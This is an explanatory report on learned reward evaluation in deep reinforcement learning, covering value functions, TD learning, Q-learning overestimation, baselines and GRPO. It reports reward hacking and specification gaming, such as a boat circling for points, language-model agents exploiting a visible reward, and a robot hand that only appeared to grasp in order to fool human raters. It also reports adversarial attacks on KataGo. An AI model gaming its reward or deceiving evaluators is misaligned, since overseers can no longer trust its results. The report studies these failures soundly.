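# Learned reward evaluation in deep reinforcement learning: agents that judge rewards by their own past performance

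## Rewards, values and hand-specified reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After the agent acts, it receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The rule that produces the reward is the reward function. In most projects, people write this rule before training starts and don't change it afterwards, which makes it a hand-specified reward function. But an agent also builds up a record of its own results, and many methods use that record to judge how good a new reward or outcome is. This report calls these methods learned reward evaluation. They range from a routine prediction inside most modern agents to language models that grade their own answers, and they differ greatly in how much of the goal people still specify.

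### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, reduce reinforcement learning to three signals passed between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each time step, the agent receives a state, a description of the current situation (such as the pieces on a board or the joint angles of a robot arm), and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and the cycle repeats. If a task has a natural end, such as checkmate or the exit of a maze, one run from start to finish is called an episode. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task using the agent's current behavior.

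The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for every state, it gives a probability to each available action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the total reward still to come, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives on the tenth step is multiplied by 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and an endless stream of +1 rewards adds up to 10 instead of growing without limit. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

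In a small maze, the agent can keep all of this in a table with one row per square. A table doesn't work for a video game, because the state is an image and hardly any image comes up twice. The "deep" in deep reinforcement learning means that a neural network replaces the table. The network takes in pixels and outputs action probabilities or a predicted return, and it applies what it learned in one situation to others that look similar. This lets the method scale, but it also means that correcting the network's output for one situation shifts its output for others. Bista, in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lists it as one of the field's standard pitfalls to assume that convergence results for tables carry over to networks.

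### What the task pays and what the agent predicts

The first pitfall on Bista's list is confusing reward with value. Reward is what the task pays at one step. Value is the return that the agent can expect from a situation onwards if it keeps following its policy:

v(s) = the expected value of G, starting from state s and following the policy

A maze in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a set of university lecture slides, shows the difference between reward and value. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step. Without discounting, the value of a square is minus the number of steps left to the goal. The square beside the goal has a value of −1, and the worst dead end has a value of −24. Along the top corridor, a square with value −12 sits between squares with values −11 and −13. Moving to either one gives a reward of −1, but moving to the −11 square leaves the agent two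 steps closer to the goal than moving to the −13 square.

A state's value can also be lower or higher than its immediate reward. Sutton and Barto give the example of a grid where the agent moves at random, loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge, and discounts future rewards at γ = 0.9. One special square gives a reward of 10 but moves the agent to the bottom edge, where it is likely to lose points, so the square's value is 8.8. Another gives a reward of 5 but moves the agent to a square where it is less likely to hit the edge, and its value is 5.3. A policy that avoided the edges would give the squares different values, even with the same rewards.

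The reward comes with the task, while the agent has to estimate value from experience, using the learning rule described in the next section. More experience can usually correct a wrong value, because it is a bad forecast. But a wrong reward function is a mistake in the task itself, so more experience tends to make the agent better at the wrong task.

### Why people write rewards by hand

For many tasks, a hand-specified reward is easy to write and works well. A chess agent can get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot that collects empty cans can get +1 per can. Anyone can read such a rule, and it stays the same for every agent that trains on it. Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should express what the designer wants achieved, "not how you want it achieved". If a chess agent also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose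 the game.

Even a reward rule that follows this advice can fail to produce the intended behaviour. One of their exercises describes a maze robot that gets +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. The designer wants the robot to escape quickly, but it shows no improvement because the return is 1 whether it escapes in ten steps or ten thousand.

The larger difficulty is that real success is often too rare to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour in AI systems, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack. Winning means fetching an amulet from the bottom of a maze of monsters and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but agents win too rarely to learn from a reward for winning alone. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which rewards killing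 monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over. Other goals are hard to specify; nobody has a precise formula for a suitably polite tone of conversation, for example. In both situations, designers use a proxy, something measurable that they hope correlates with what they want.

Even experts can choose these proxies badly. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward function by trial and error. They then gave 30 experts a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty at random and can eat only when it is not thirsty. Its goal is to be fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. The reward function consists of just four numbers,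 one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended.

Booth and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how the experts thought about reward. The experts treated each reward as a grade for how good a state is, but the algorithm adds rewards up over time, so an agent can collect a modest reward for a halfway state again and again. For example, if "hungry but not thirsty" earns as much as "fed and not thirsty", the best policy is to stand at the water and drink. These were experts designing rewards for a toy world, so people seem unlikely to do better when the reward function has dozens of terms.

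### The boat that never finished

The best-known failure of this kind comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent they trained to play it. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would reflect finishing the race.

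The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to reach them just as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players, despite repeatedly catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way along the track.

The learning algorithm had worked correctly. With γ = 0.9, a loop that gives 1 point on every step has a discounted return of 10, which is more than a single reward of 8 for crossing the finish line. The track also contributed to the problem. Dharna and colleagues point out that the same scoring rule would probably not have produced endless circling on a track with a different layout of targets, or with no lagoon.

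That is a reason to use the word specification broadly. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses it for everything that defines the agent's task, including the reward function, the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. In one of its examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A better reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily forget one of these conditions, and a stronger algorithm is more likely to find the omission.

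Reward hacking means scoring highly on the reward used in training while failing at what the designers wanted. The neighbouring term, specification gaming, covers any behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective and misses its intended outcome. Some writers keep "reward hacking" for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring device itself, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) does. The boat qualifies under either usage. (A formal definition, of when a reward function is hackable at all, comes much later.)

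Language models can also exploit a hand-specified reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rebuilt a simplified boat race as a text grid, in which arrow tiles reward the agent for moving in the right direction and a hidden score measures real progress around the track. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the task, repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow tile. Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller open models on the visible reward, and those with 7 and 14 billion parameters settled into the same back-and-forth, with a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. An untrained but stronger reasoning model that drove proper laps got a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48, so the visible reward barely separated the two behaviours. The small models had shown no such gap between visible reward and hidden score before training, so here the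 training produced it.

The same effect may also occur outside toy grids. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while a related model with added reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. The test covered only one model family under one protocol, and the survey does not claim a general trend from it.

### Where the agent's own record comes in

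Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, even when it physically runs inside the same machine. They reason that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. Learned reward evaluation challenges this boundary, barely in some forms and greatly in others.

Go back to the maze with its −1 per step. Suppose that the agent has been averaging 20 steps per run, for a return of −20, and that a new run takes 18 steps. Its record can enter in several ways:

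- It can feed a prediction. The agent's value function, learned from earlier runs, moves a little from −20 towards −18. The reward function remains as people wrote it.
- It can centre or scale the learning update. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, the expected result, and gets an advantage of −18 − (−20) = +2, which sets how strongly it reinforces the actions of that run. The task still pays −1 per step.
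- It can change the reward itself. Nath, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *SIBRE*, replace the last reward of an episode with the return minus a performance threshold that trails the agent's past returns. At a threshold of −20 the run ends with a reward of +2. Had the agent been averaging 16 steps, the identical run would have ended with −2.
- It can shape the reward function. An outer process trains agents under several candidate rules, compares how they turned out, and rewrites the rule.
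- It can replace the outside signal. Nothing checks whether the agent got out. This would be an odd way to run a maze, but a language model can answer a question several times and earn reward for agreeing with its own majority.

The same +2 appears in two of these. The advantage is an intermediate value used to compute the learning update, while the SIBRE reward is what the agent receives, so the agent's value function learns to predict it.

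The rest of the text describes what still comes from outside the agent in each of these routes. This matters because a reward that depends on the agent's history can have loopholes like any other reward. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Whidden (2024) trained to play Pokémon Red. The agent earned a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen in its stored record, which was meant to make it explore. It left the first room but then stayed at a spot in the starting town where animated water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Whidden fixed this by raising the threshold for what counted as new. The record came from the agent's own history, but a person chose the threshold and noticed that the agent had stopped travelling.

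A reward model trained on human preferences works differently. People compare pairs of the agent's attempts, a network learns to predict which attempt they would prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. Because the model learns from people's judgments rather than the agent's results, its weak points include whatever people fail to notice. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it was grasping the object.

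## Learned value functions and their errors

Almost every deep reinforcement learning agent predicts its future return and uses the prediction to choose actions. The agent doesn't change the reward function that people wrote, but its predictions can be wrong even when that function is right.

### Learning a prediction from the next prediction

An agent could estimate the value of a maze square by walking from it to the exit many times and averaging the returns. It would then have to finish a whole run before it learned anything. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, makes a small correction after every step instead:

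1. The agent is in state s, and its value function predicts a return of V(s).
2. The agent acts, and the environment returns a reward R and a new state s′.
3. The value function predicts the return from the new state, V(s′).
4. The agent compares its old prediction with R + γV(s′), which is usually the better estimate because one step of it has now actually happened. The difference is the TD error, written δ (delta).
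5. The agent moves the old prediction part of the way towards the new estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far.

As formulas:

δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

In the maze, the last two squares before the exit are A and then B. Every step gives a reward of −1, and γ = 1. All predictions start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the exit always has a value of 0 because no rewards follow it.

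The first run starts on B. The agent steps to the exit and receives −1, so the error is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, and the prediction for B drops from 0 to −0.5. The next run starts on A. The agent steps to B and receives −1. The prediction for B is now −0.5, so the error is −1 + (−0.5) − 0 = −1.5, and the prediction for A drops from 0 to −0.75.

The true values are −1 for B and −2 for A, so both predictions are still too high. The update to A used a prediction for B that was only half right, but it still moved A's prediction in the right direction. Over more runs, B's prediction approaches −1, A's approaches −2, and the predictions for squares further back improve in turn.

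Researchers call it bootstrapping when the agent uses one guess to correct another. Bista also lists forgetting that TD learning does this as a pitfall. An error in one prediction becomes part of the target for the prediction before it, and can spread backwards through the whole value function. But bootstrapping also lets the agent learn from every step. In 1988, Sutton argued that TD methods use experience more efficiently than conventional methods, converge faster and produce better predictions.

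Once the predictions are accurate, a step in the right direction produces no error. In the top corridor of the maze, moving from the −12 square to the −11 square gives an error of −1 + (−11) − (−12) = 0. Moving the wrong way, to the −13 square, gives −1 + (−13) − (−12) = −2. The error can therefore be used to evaluate actions as well as to correct predictions.

### From predictions to actions

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, predicts a return for each action in a state instead of one return for the state as a whole. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes tries another one. After each step it updates the prediction for the action it took:

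Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The "max" is the highest prediction among the actions a′ available in the next state. The update therefore assumes that the agent will choose the action with the highest prediction from then on, even if it is about to experiment. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that this method finds an optimal policy when the predictions are stored in a table, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate decreases suitably.

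Actor-critic methods split the work. The critic is a value function, and the actor is the policy. Both learn from the same TD error but use it differently. The critic changes its predictions so as to bring the error closer to zero, while the actor makes an action more likely after a positive error and less likely after a negative one. After the wrong turn in the corridor, with its error of −2, the actor becomes less likely to turn that way again. In the basic design, the actor never receives the reward itself. All that reaches it is the critic's error, so a bad critic can teach bad behaviour from perfectly good rewards. (Critics for language models come up in the next section.)

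Q-learning became unstable when a neural network replaced the table. Successive frames of a video game are nearly identical, so the network trains on long runs of almost the same example. The target also moves, because each update to Q(s, a) shifts the network's outputs for similar states, including the prediction used to compute the target. Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that previous attempts to combine Q-learning with neural networks had largely failed because learning was unstable.

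The deep Q-network (DQN) from DeepMind, the AI laboratory where Silver worked, addressed each problem. It stored the agent's experiences and trained on random samples of them, which mixed old situations with new ones. It also computed its targets with a second copy of the network that was updated only periodically, so the targets stayed fixed between updates. DeepMind trained a separate DQN agent on each of 50 Atari games, with the screen as input and the game score as the reward, and the agents reached human level in almost half of them. Results ranged from 2,539% of the human score in Video Pinball to 0% in Montezuma's Revenge, where the first points come only after a long series of correct moves, so the network had no reward to learn from.

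Silver describes a later actor-critic method, A3C, that varied the training data by running many copies of the agent in parallel instead of storing old experiences. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo used a value network to predict the winner from a board position, a policy network to choose moves, and a search through possible continuations. It beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016.

### What a wrong prediction does

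None of these methods changes the task. If the value function predicts −5 for a corridor that takes 8 steps, the agent still receives a total reward of −8, which shows that the prediction was too high. (The distinction is less clear for methods that use changes in predicted value as rewards, which a later section covers.) But the agent has only its predictions when it chooses an action, so they determine where it goes and what it learns about next.

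Suppose an agent using Q-learning stands at a junction and receives a reward of −1 for each step. Going left leads out in 12 steps, and going right leads out in 8. The agent correctly predicts −12 for left but wrongly predicts −15 for right. It goes left, the result matches its prediction, and it doesn't discover that right is shorter. Had it predicted −5 for right, it would have gone right, needed 8 steps and corrected the estimate. A prediction that is too high tends to get corrected because the agent tries that action, while one that is too low can persist because the agent avoids it. This is why designers make agents try random actions or start with predictions that are deliberately too high.

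An agent with bad predictions scores poorly on its own reward, unlike the CoastRunners boat, so anyone can detect the problem by measuring its actual return. More experience helps only if it includes the situations where the predictions are wrong and some outside signal for correcting them.

### Checkers without a reward

Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned without that outside signal. In 1959 Samuel reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of playing to play better checkers than its programmer. Samuel gave the program the rules, a "sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, without saying how much each one counted or whether it was good or bad. The sense of direction was a small deduction for each move of look-ahead, which made the program prefer a quick win to a slow one.

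The program scored a position by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. It learned by playing against another version of itself. Sutton calls this the earliest and best-known use of a TD method: for each pair of successive positions, the program used the difference between their evaluations to modify the earlier one. (The later evaluation came from a short search through possible moves.) But Samuel included no explicit reward, and gave the ends of games no special treatment. Without a reward or discounting, the error shrinks to

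δ = V(s′) − V(s)

If every position has a value of 5, whether it is winning or hopeless, then every error is 5 − 5 = 0 and the program has nothing left to learn. The values are consistent with each other but useless for choosing a move. With a reward of +1 for winning, the last step of a won game would have an error of 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, where the 0 is the value after the game ends. The correction would then spread back to earlier positions.

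To guard against learning a useless evaluation, Samuel gave the most important feature, piece advantage, a large weight that learning could not change. Piece advantage is roughly how many more pieces the program had than its opponent. It correlates closely with winning in checkers, so fixing its weight amounted to putting a hand-specified goal in the evaluation. This made a useless evaluation less likely but didn't rule one out, because the adjustable weights could still combine to cancel the fixed one.

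During long sessions of self-play, the program sometimes got worse. Samuel got it improving again by resetting its largest weight to zero. He thought the program had been stuck in a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves. It may equally have drifted into an evaluation that was self-consistent but had little to do with winning. The record doesn't show which happened. Either way, a person had to notice the decline and intervene. The program reached a better-than-average standard, and fairly good amateurs found it "tricky but beatable".

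Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, from the early 1990s, also learned an evaluation from games against itself. Unlike Samuel's program, it received a reward for winning, so its predictions had to agree in the end with who won. All other rewards were zero, so for most moves the error was again the difference between two predictions. The first version started from random weights, and its early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won almost by accident. After about 300,000 games it played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including one that had trained on a large collection of expert moves. TD-Gammon also had a neural network and far more computing power than Samuel's program, so its results don't show how much the reward contributed.

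### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Even with a sound reward, Q-learning has a bias built into its formula. Imagine a state with ten actions, all truly worth zero. The agent has tried each of them a few times, with some good luck and some bad, and its estimates are:

0.3, −1.1, 0.8, −0.2, 1.6, −0.7, 0.0, 0.4, −1.3, 0.2

These estimates average exactly zero, so as a group they are unbiased. But the formula uses the highest one, 1.6, as the value of the state. This is too high, because it comes from the action that had the luckiest results.

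The size of the bias depends on the noise and on the number of actions. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the higher of two estimates is on average about 0.56 too high. With ten actions the excess is about 1.54, and with a hundred it is about 2.5. An agent with more actions therefore overestimates its prospects by more, even if all the actions are poor.

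Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier estimates. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to the ten-action state gets a target that is 0.9 × 1.54, or about 1.4, too high. If the state before it also has ten noisy estimates, it adds its own excess. In the extreme case where fresh noise of this size enters at every state, the bias b settles where b = 0.9(b + 1.54), which is about 13.9, in a task where everything is worth zero. The bias is smaller in real training because the noise shrinks as data accumulate. Overestimation harms the agent's choices when it inflates some actions much more than others, since an equal excess everywhere leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

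Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, QA and QB, and trains them on separate experience. When the agent updates QA, it uses QA to choose the best-looking next action but takes that action's value from QB:

QA(s, a) ← QA(s, a) + α[R + γ QB(s′, a\*) − QA(s, a)], where a\* is the action with the highest QA(s′, a′)

In the example, QA would still choose the action with the estimate of 1.6. But QB learned about that action from different tries, which were as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so its estimate averages zero. Updates to QB swap the roles. When the actions differ in value, the method can slightly underestimate the highest value, because QA will sometimes choose a worse action.

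A version for deep networks, double DQN, followed in 2015. It uses the main network to choose the action and takes that action's value from the older copy of the network that DQN already kept. Because the copy is an earlier state of the same network, the two share many errors and the correction is only partial, but double DQN still outperformed DQN.

### Actions that are missing from the data

The bias from noisy estimates shrinks when the agent tries each action more often. More training doesn't improve the estimate for an action that is missing from the data.

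Suppose a warehouse robot's driving logs cover only speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, with average returns of 4, 5 and 6. A network trained on these logs may continue the trend and predict a return of 13 at 10 metres per second, although at that speed the robot would tip over at the first corner. The logs contain no data that would correct this prediction. Because Q-learning takes the maximum over all speeds, it would select this overestimate.

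A robot that learned on the job would try the high speed, fall over and lower its estimate, correcting its optimism as at the maze junction. Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of records, has no such correction. The estimate stays at 13, and bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states, so even the predictions for speeds in the logs start to rise. Training for longer on the same logs makes the value function more consistent with its own mistake, much as Samuel's program could become consistent with a useless evaluation. The reward function may be flawless, but the logs contain no reward for the high speed that could correct this prediction.

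The usual remedies make the agent cautious. One is to allow only actions that resemble those in the records. Another is to train the value function to predict low values for unfamiliar actions. With either remedy, the agent can't discover that an untested action is better. Perhaps 4 metres per second would have been fine. The reward function doesn't specify how far beyond the evidence the agent may go, so someone has to decide.

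### A critic and a policy that learned different things

The same gap can appear when a trained agent meets situations that its training didn't include. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues, examined this in CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right.

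This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) restates the definition, in which a policy that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a new environment, while it still acts capably and appears to pursue a different goal. The failure requires that training was too uniform, or that some proxy was correlated with the intended goal in training but not afterward.

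Langosco and colleagues had trained their agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, so they could compare what the actor and critic had learned. The two had learned different proxies. The actor moved the agent as far right as it could, even when that took it past a wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions where the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed it. If the actor had followed the critic's values, the agent would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it.

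The actor and critic can diverge because a PPO agent stops using its critic once training ends. The critic's errors shaped the actor in the training levels, where stopping at the wall and going right led to the same place. In a new kind of level, the actor follows the behavior it learned in training, without the critic. The states a critic rates highest are therefore a poor guide to what an actor-critic agent will do. The finding comes from one game and one training method, so it doesn't establish how often the actor and critic diverge.

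Researchers later looked for training methods that keep agents from learning the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. The standard one maximizes the average return over the training levels. If the coin is in an unusual place in only a few levels, doing badly in them barely lowers the average. The alternative minimizes the policy's largest regret in any level, where regret is the gap between the most the policy could have earned and what it did earn. A policy that ignores the coin has a large regret in the unusual levels, so this objective penalizes it even when those levels are rare.

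The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately optimizes the average, but not when it approximately optimizes the worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied levels produced the wrong goal. Current regret-based methods were less prone to this, although they didn't always reach the solution the theory requires. These results concern what policies do, and they leave open whether the same training would also align the critic's proxy with the actor's.

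### Go programs that were sure of winning

In CoinRun, one could still partly blame the designers, because their levels never separated the coin from the right-hand wall. Designers are harder to blame in Go, where the reward is winning and a program can play itself millions of times under the exact rules it will face later.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns in this way. Its network has one output that proposes moves and another, the value head, that predicts the chance of winning. The value head learns from the results of self-play games. To choose a move, KataGo searches through possible continuations and uses the value head to evaluate the resulting positions. Programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

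Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by setting up positions in which KataGo passed too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

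Another attacker, trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, uses a "cyclic" attack: it lures KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 test games against the defended KataGo playing without search. Against the undefended version, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo used 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games.

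The attacker is weak at Go and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo's value head is badly wrong about these rings. In a typical lost game, KataGo's predicted chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often only one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat because it let KataGo detect the capture more moves ahead, but the search evaluates distant positions with the same value head that is wrong about them.

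A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose. Wang and colleagues also ran their attacker unchanged against two other superhuman programs. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but a player this weak should not win any.

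KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the existing attacker won none of 50 games against a new network trained this way, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from the same programme and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to withstand it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They then trained fresh attackers against each defended program:

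| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in self-play, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in self-play, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions in self-play, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
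| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which was new, got KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit. The rule against repeating earlier board positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

The defences had some effect. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same project by the research organisation FAR.AI, adds that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence won only 4% when its opponent searched 4,096 positions. Attackers also needed more computing power than before. But each defended program still lost to some version of the ring, a shape that people easily learn to recognise.

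KataGo's developer suggested that the blind spot comes from the type of network. Convolutional networks build up their picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they may have learned a local test for whether a group of stones is safe that fails on large rings. But the vision transformer, which doesn't work this way, failed too, so Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause. In self-play, both sides share the same habits and misjudgments and rarely exploit them, so the value head gets few results that contradict its estimates. This is the missing-data problem again, except that here an opponent deliberately steers the game into positions that the training data rarely covers.

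The architecture may still matter somewhat. *ResTNet* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reports that the cyclic attacker's average success rate fell significantly from 70.44%. Withstanding an existing attacker is easier than withstanding a new one, though. KataGo's patched networks also withstood the existing attacker, but a newly trained one beat them. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or replacing plain self-play with methods that keep a population of different opponents.

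The newest networks in these tests date from May 2024. In ordinary play, KataGo is still far ahead of people. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, had a two-stone head start when he beat it 2–1 in July 2026, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the Chinese news site 观察者网. Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding solid territory. The expert on Wang's team, who knew about the rings, had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

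In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie, who had lost 0–3 to AlphaGo, described the same weakness in a livestream. According to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing in a deliberately foolish, chaotic way, even after giving them nine stones. This remark is weak evidence about any particular network, and testing whether the 2026 versions of KataGo still misjudge the rings would require training a new attacker.

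## Comparing a result with the agent's other results

The maze run that returned −18 had an advantage of +2 because its baseline was −20. A critic can predict the baseline, or the agent can compute it from its other attempts without a learned prediction. A short proof shows how much harm a bad baseline can do.

### Why a baseline doesn't change the goal

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly: they sample an attempt, see what it earned and make its actions more or less likely. For an attempt that consists of one action a, the formula is

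∇J = E[R ∇log π(a)]

J is the expected return, R is the return of the attempt, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity fastest, so ∇log π(a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. E is an average over the actions that the policy samples. For a language model, the action can be a whole response to a prompt.

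Subtracting a baseline b replaces R with R − b, which adds the term −b E[∇log π(a)]. That average is always zero:

E[∇log π(a)] = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

The second step uses the rule that ∇log π = ∇π / π. The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

The proof takes the baseline b outside the average, which works only if b does not depend on the action the policy picks. The baseline can still depend on the maze, the prompt or earlier attempts. If b were the attempt's own return, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing.

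Subtracting a baseline from the return makes the policy's updates less noisy. Suppose the policy goes left or right at a junction with equal probability, and one parameter controls the choice. A run to the left changes the parameter by 0.5 times the return, and a run to the right changes it by −0.5 times the return. Left returns −18 and right returns −22. Without a baseline, the changes are −9 for left and +11 for right. They average +1, which favours left, but half of the runs move the parameter in the wrong direction. With a baseline of −20, the advantages are +2 and −2, and both runs change the parameter by +1. A poor baseline of −10 gives changes of −4 and +6, which are noisier but still average +1.

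A bad critic can still cause the agent to learn bad behaviour, as noted earlier, because the critic's predictions enter the TD error, R + γV(s′) − V(s), in two places. The last term, V(s), is a baseline, so mistakes in it only add noise. But V(s′) replaces the rest of the real return, and it depends on the action. If the critic overrates the square to the left, the agent learns to go left. Many actor-critic methods have a setting, λ (lambda), that controls how much they rely on these later predictions. At λ = 1 they use the actual return, and the critic is only a baseline. Lower values rely more on the predictions, which reduces noise but lets the critic's mistakes bias what the agent learns.

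### Four attempts at one problem

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, trains language models without a critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a checker scores each one, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. (Some methods replace the checker with the model's majority vote, which a later section covers.)

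If four attempts at a maths problem score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their average is 0.5, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. Strictly speaking, this average breaks the condition on baselines because it includes each attempt's own score. A leave-one-out baseline avoids that by averaging only the other attempts' scores. Those average 1/3 for a correct attempt and 2/3 for a wrong one, so the advantages become +2/3 and −2/3.

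The violation is harmless because it shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which leaves the direction unchanged. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that the group-mean advantage is always the leave-one-out advantage times (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of attempts. Here, the group-mean advantage is 3/4 of 2/3, or 0.5.

The original GRPO formula then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. In this group it is 0.5:

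| Score | Minus the group mean | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.67 | +1 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −1 |

GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. If a response has two pages of good reasoning and a mistake in the last line, GRPO makes all of it less likely.

### Extra weight for hard and easy prompts

Dividing by the standard deviation rescales each group's advantages by an amount that depends on the spread of its rewards. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If seven in eight succeed, the one failure gets about −2.65. If half succeed, every advantage is +1 or −1.

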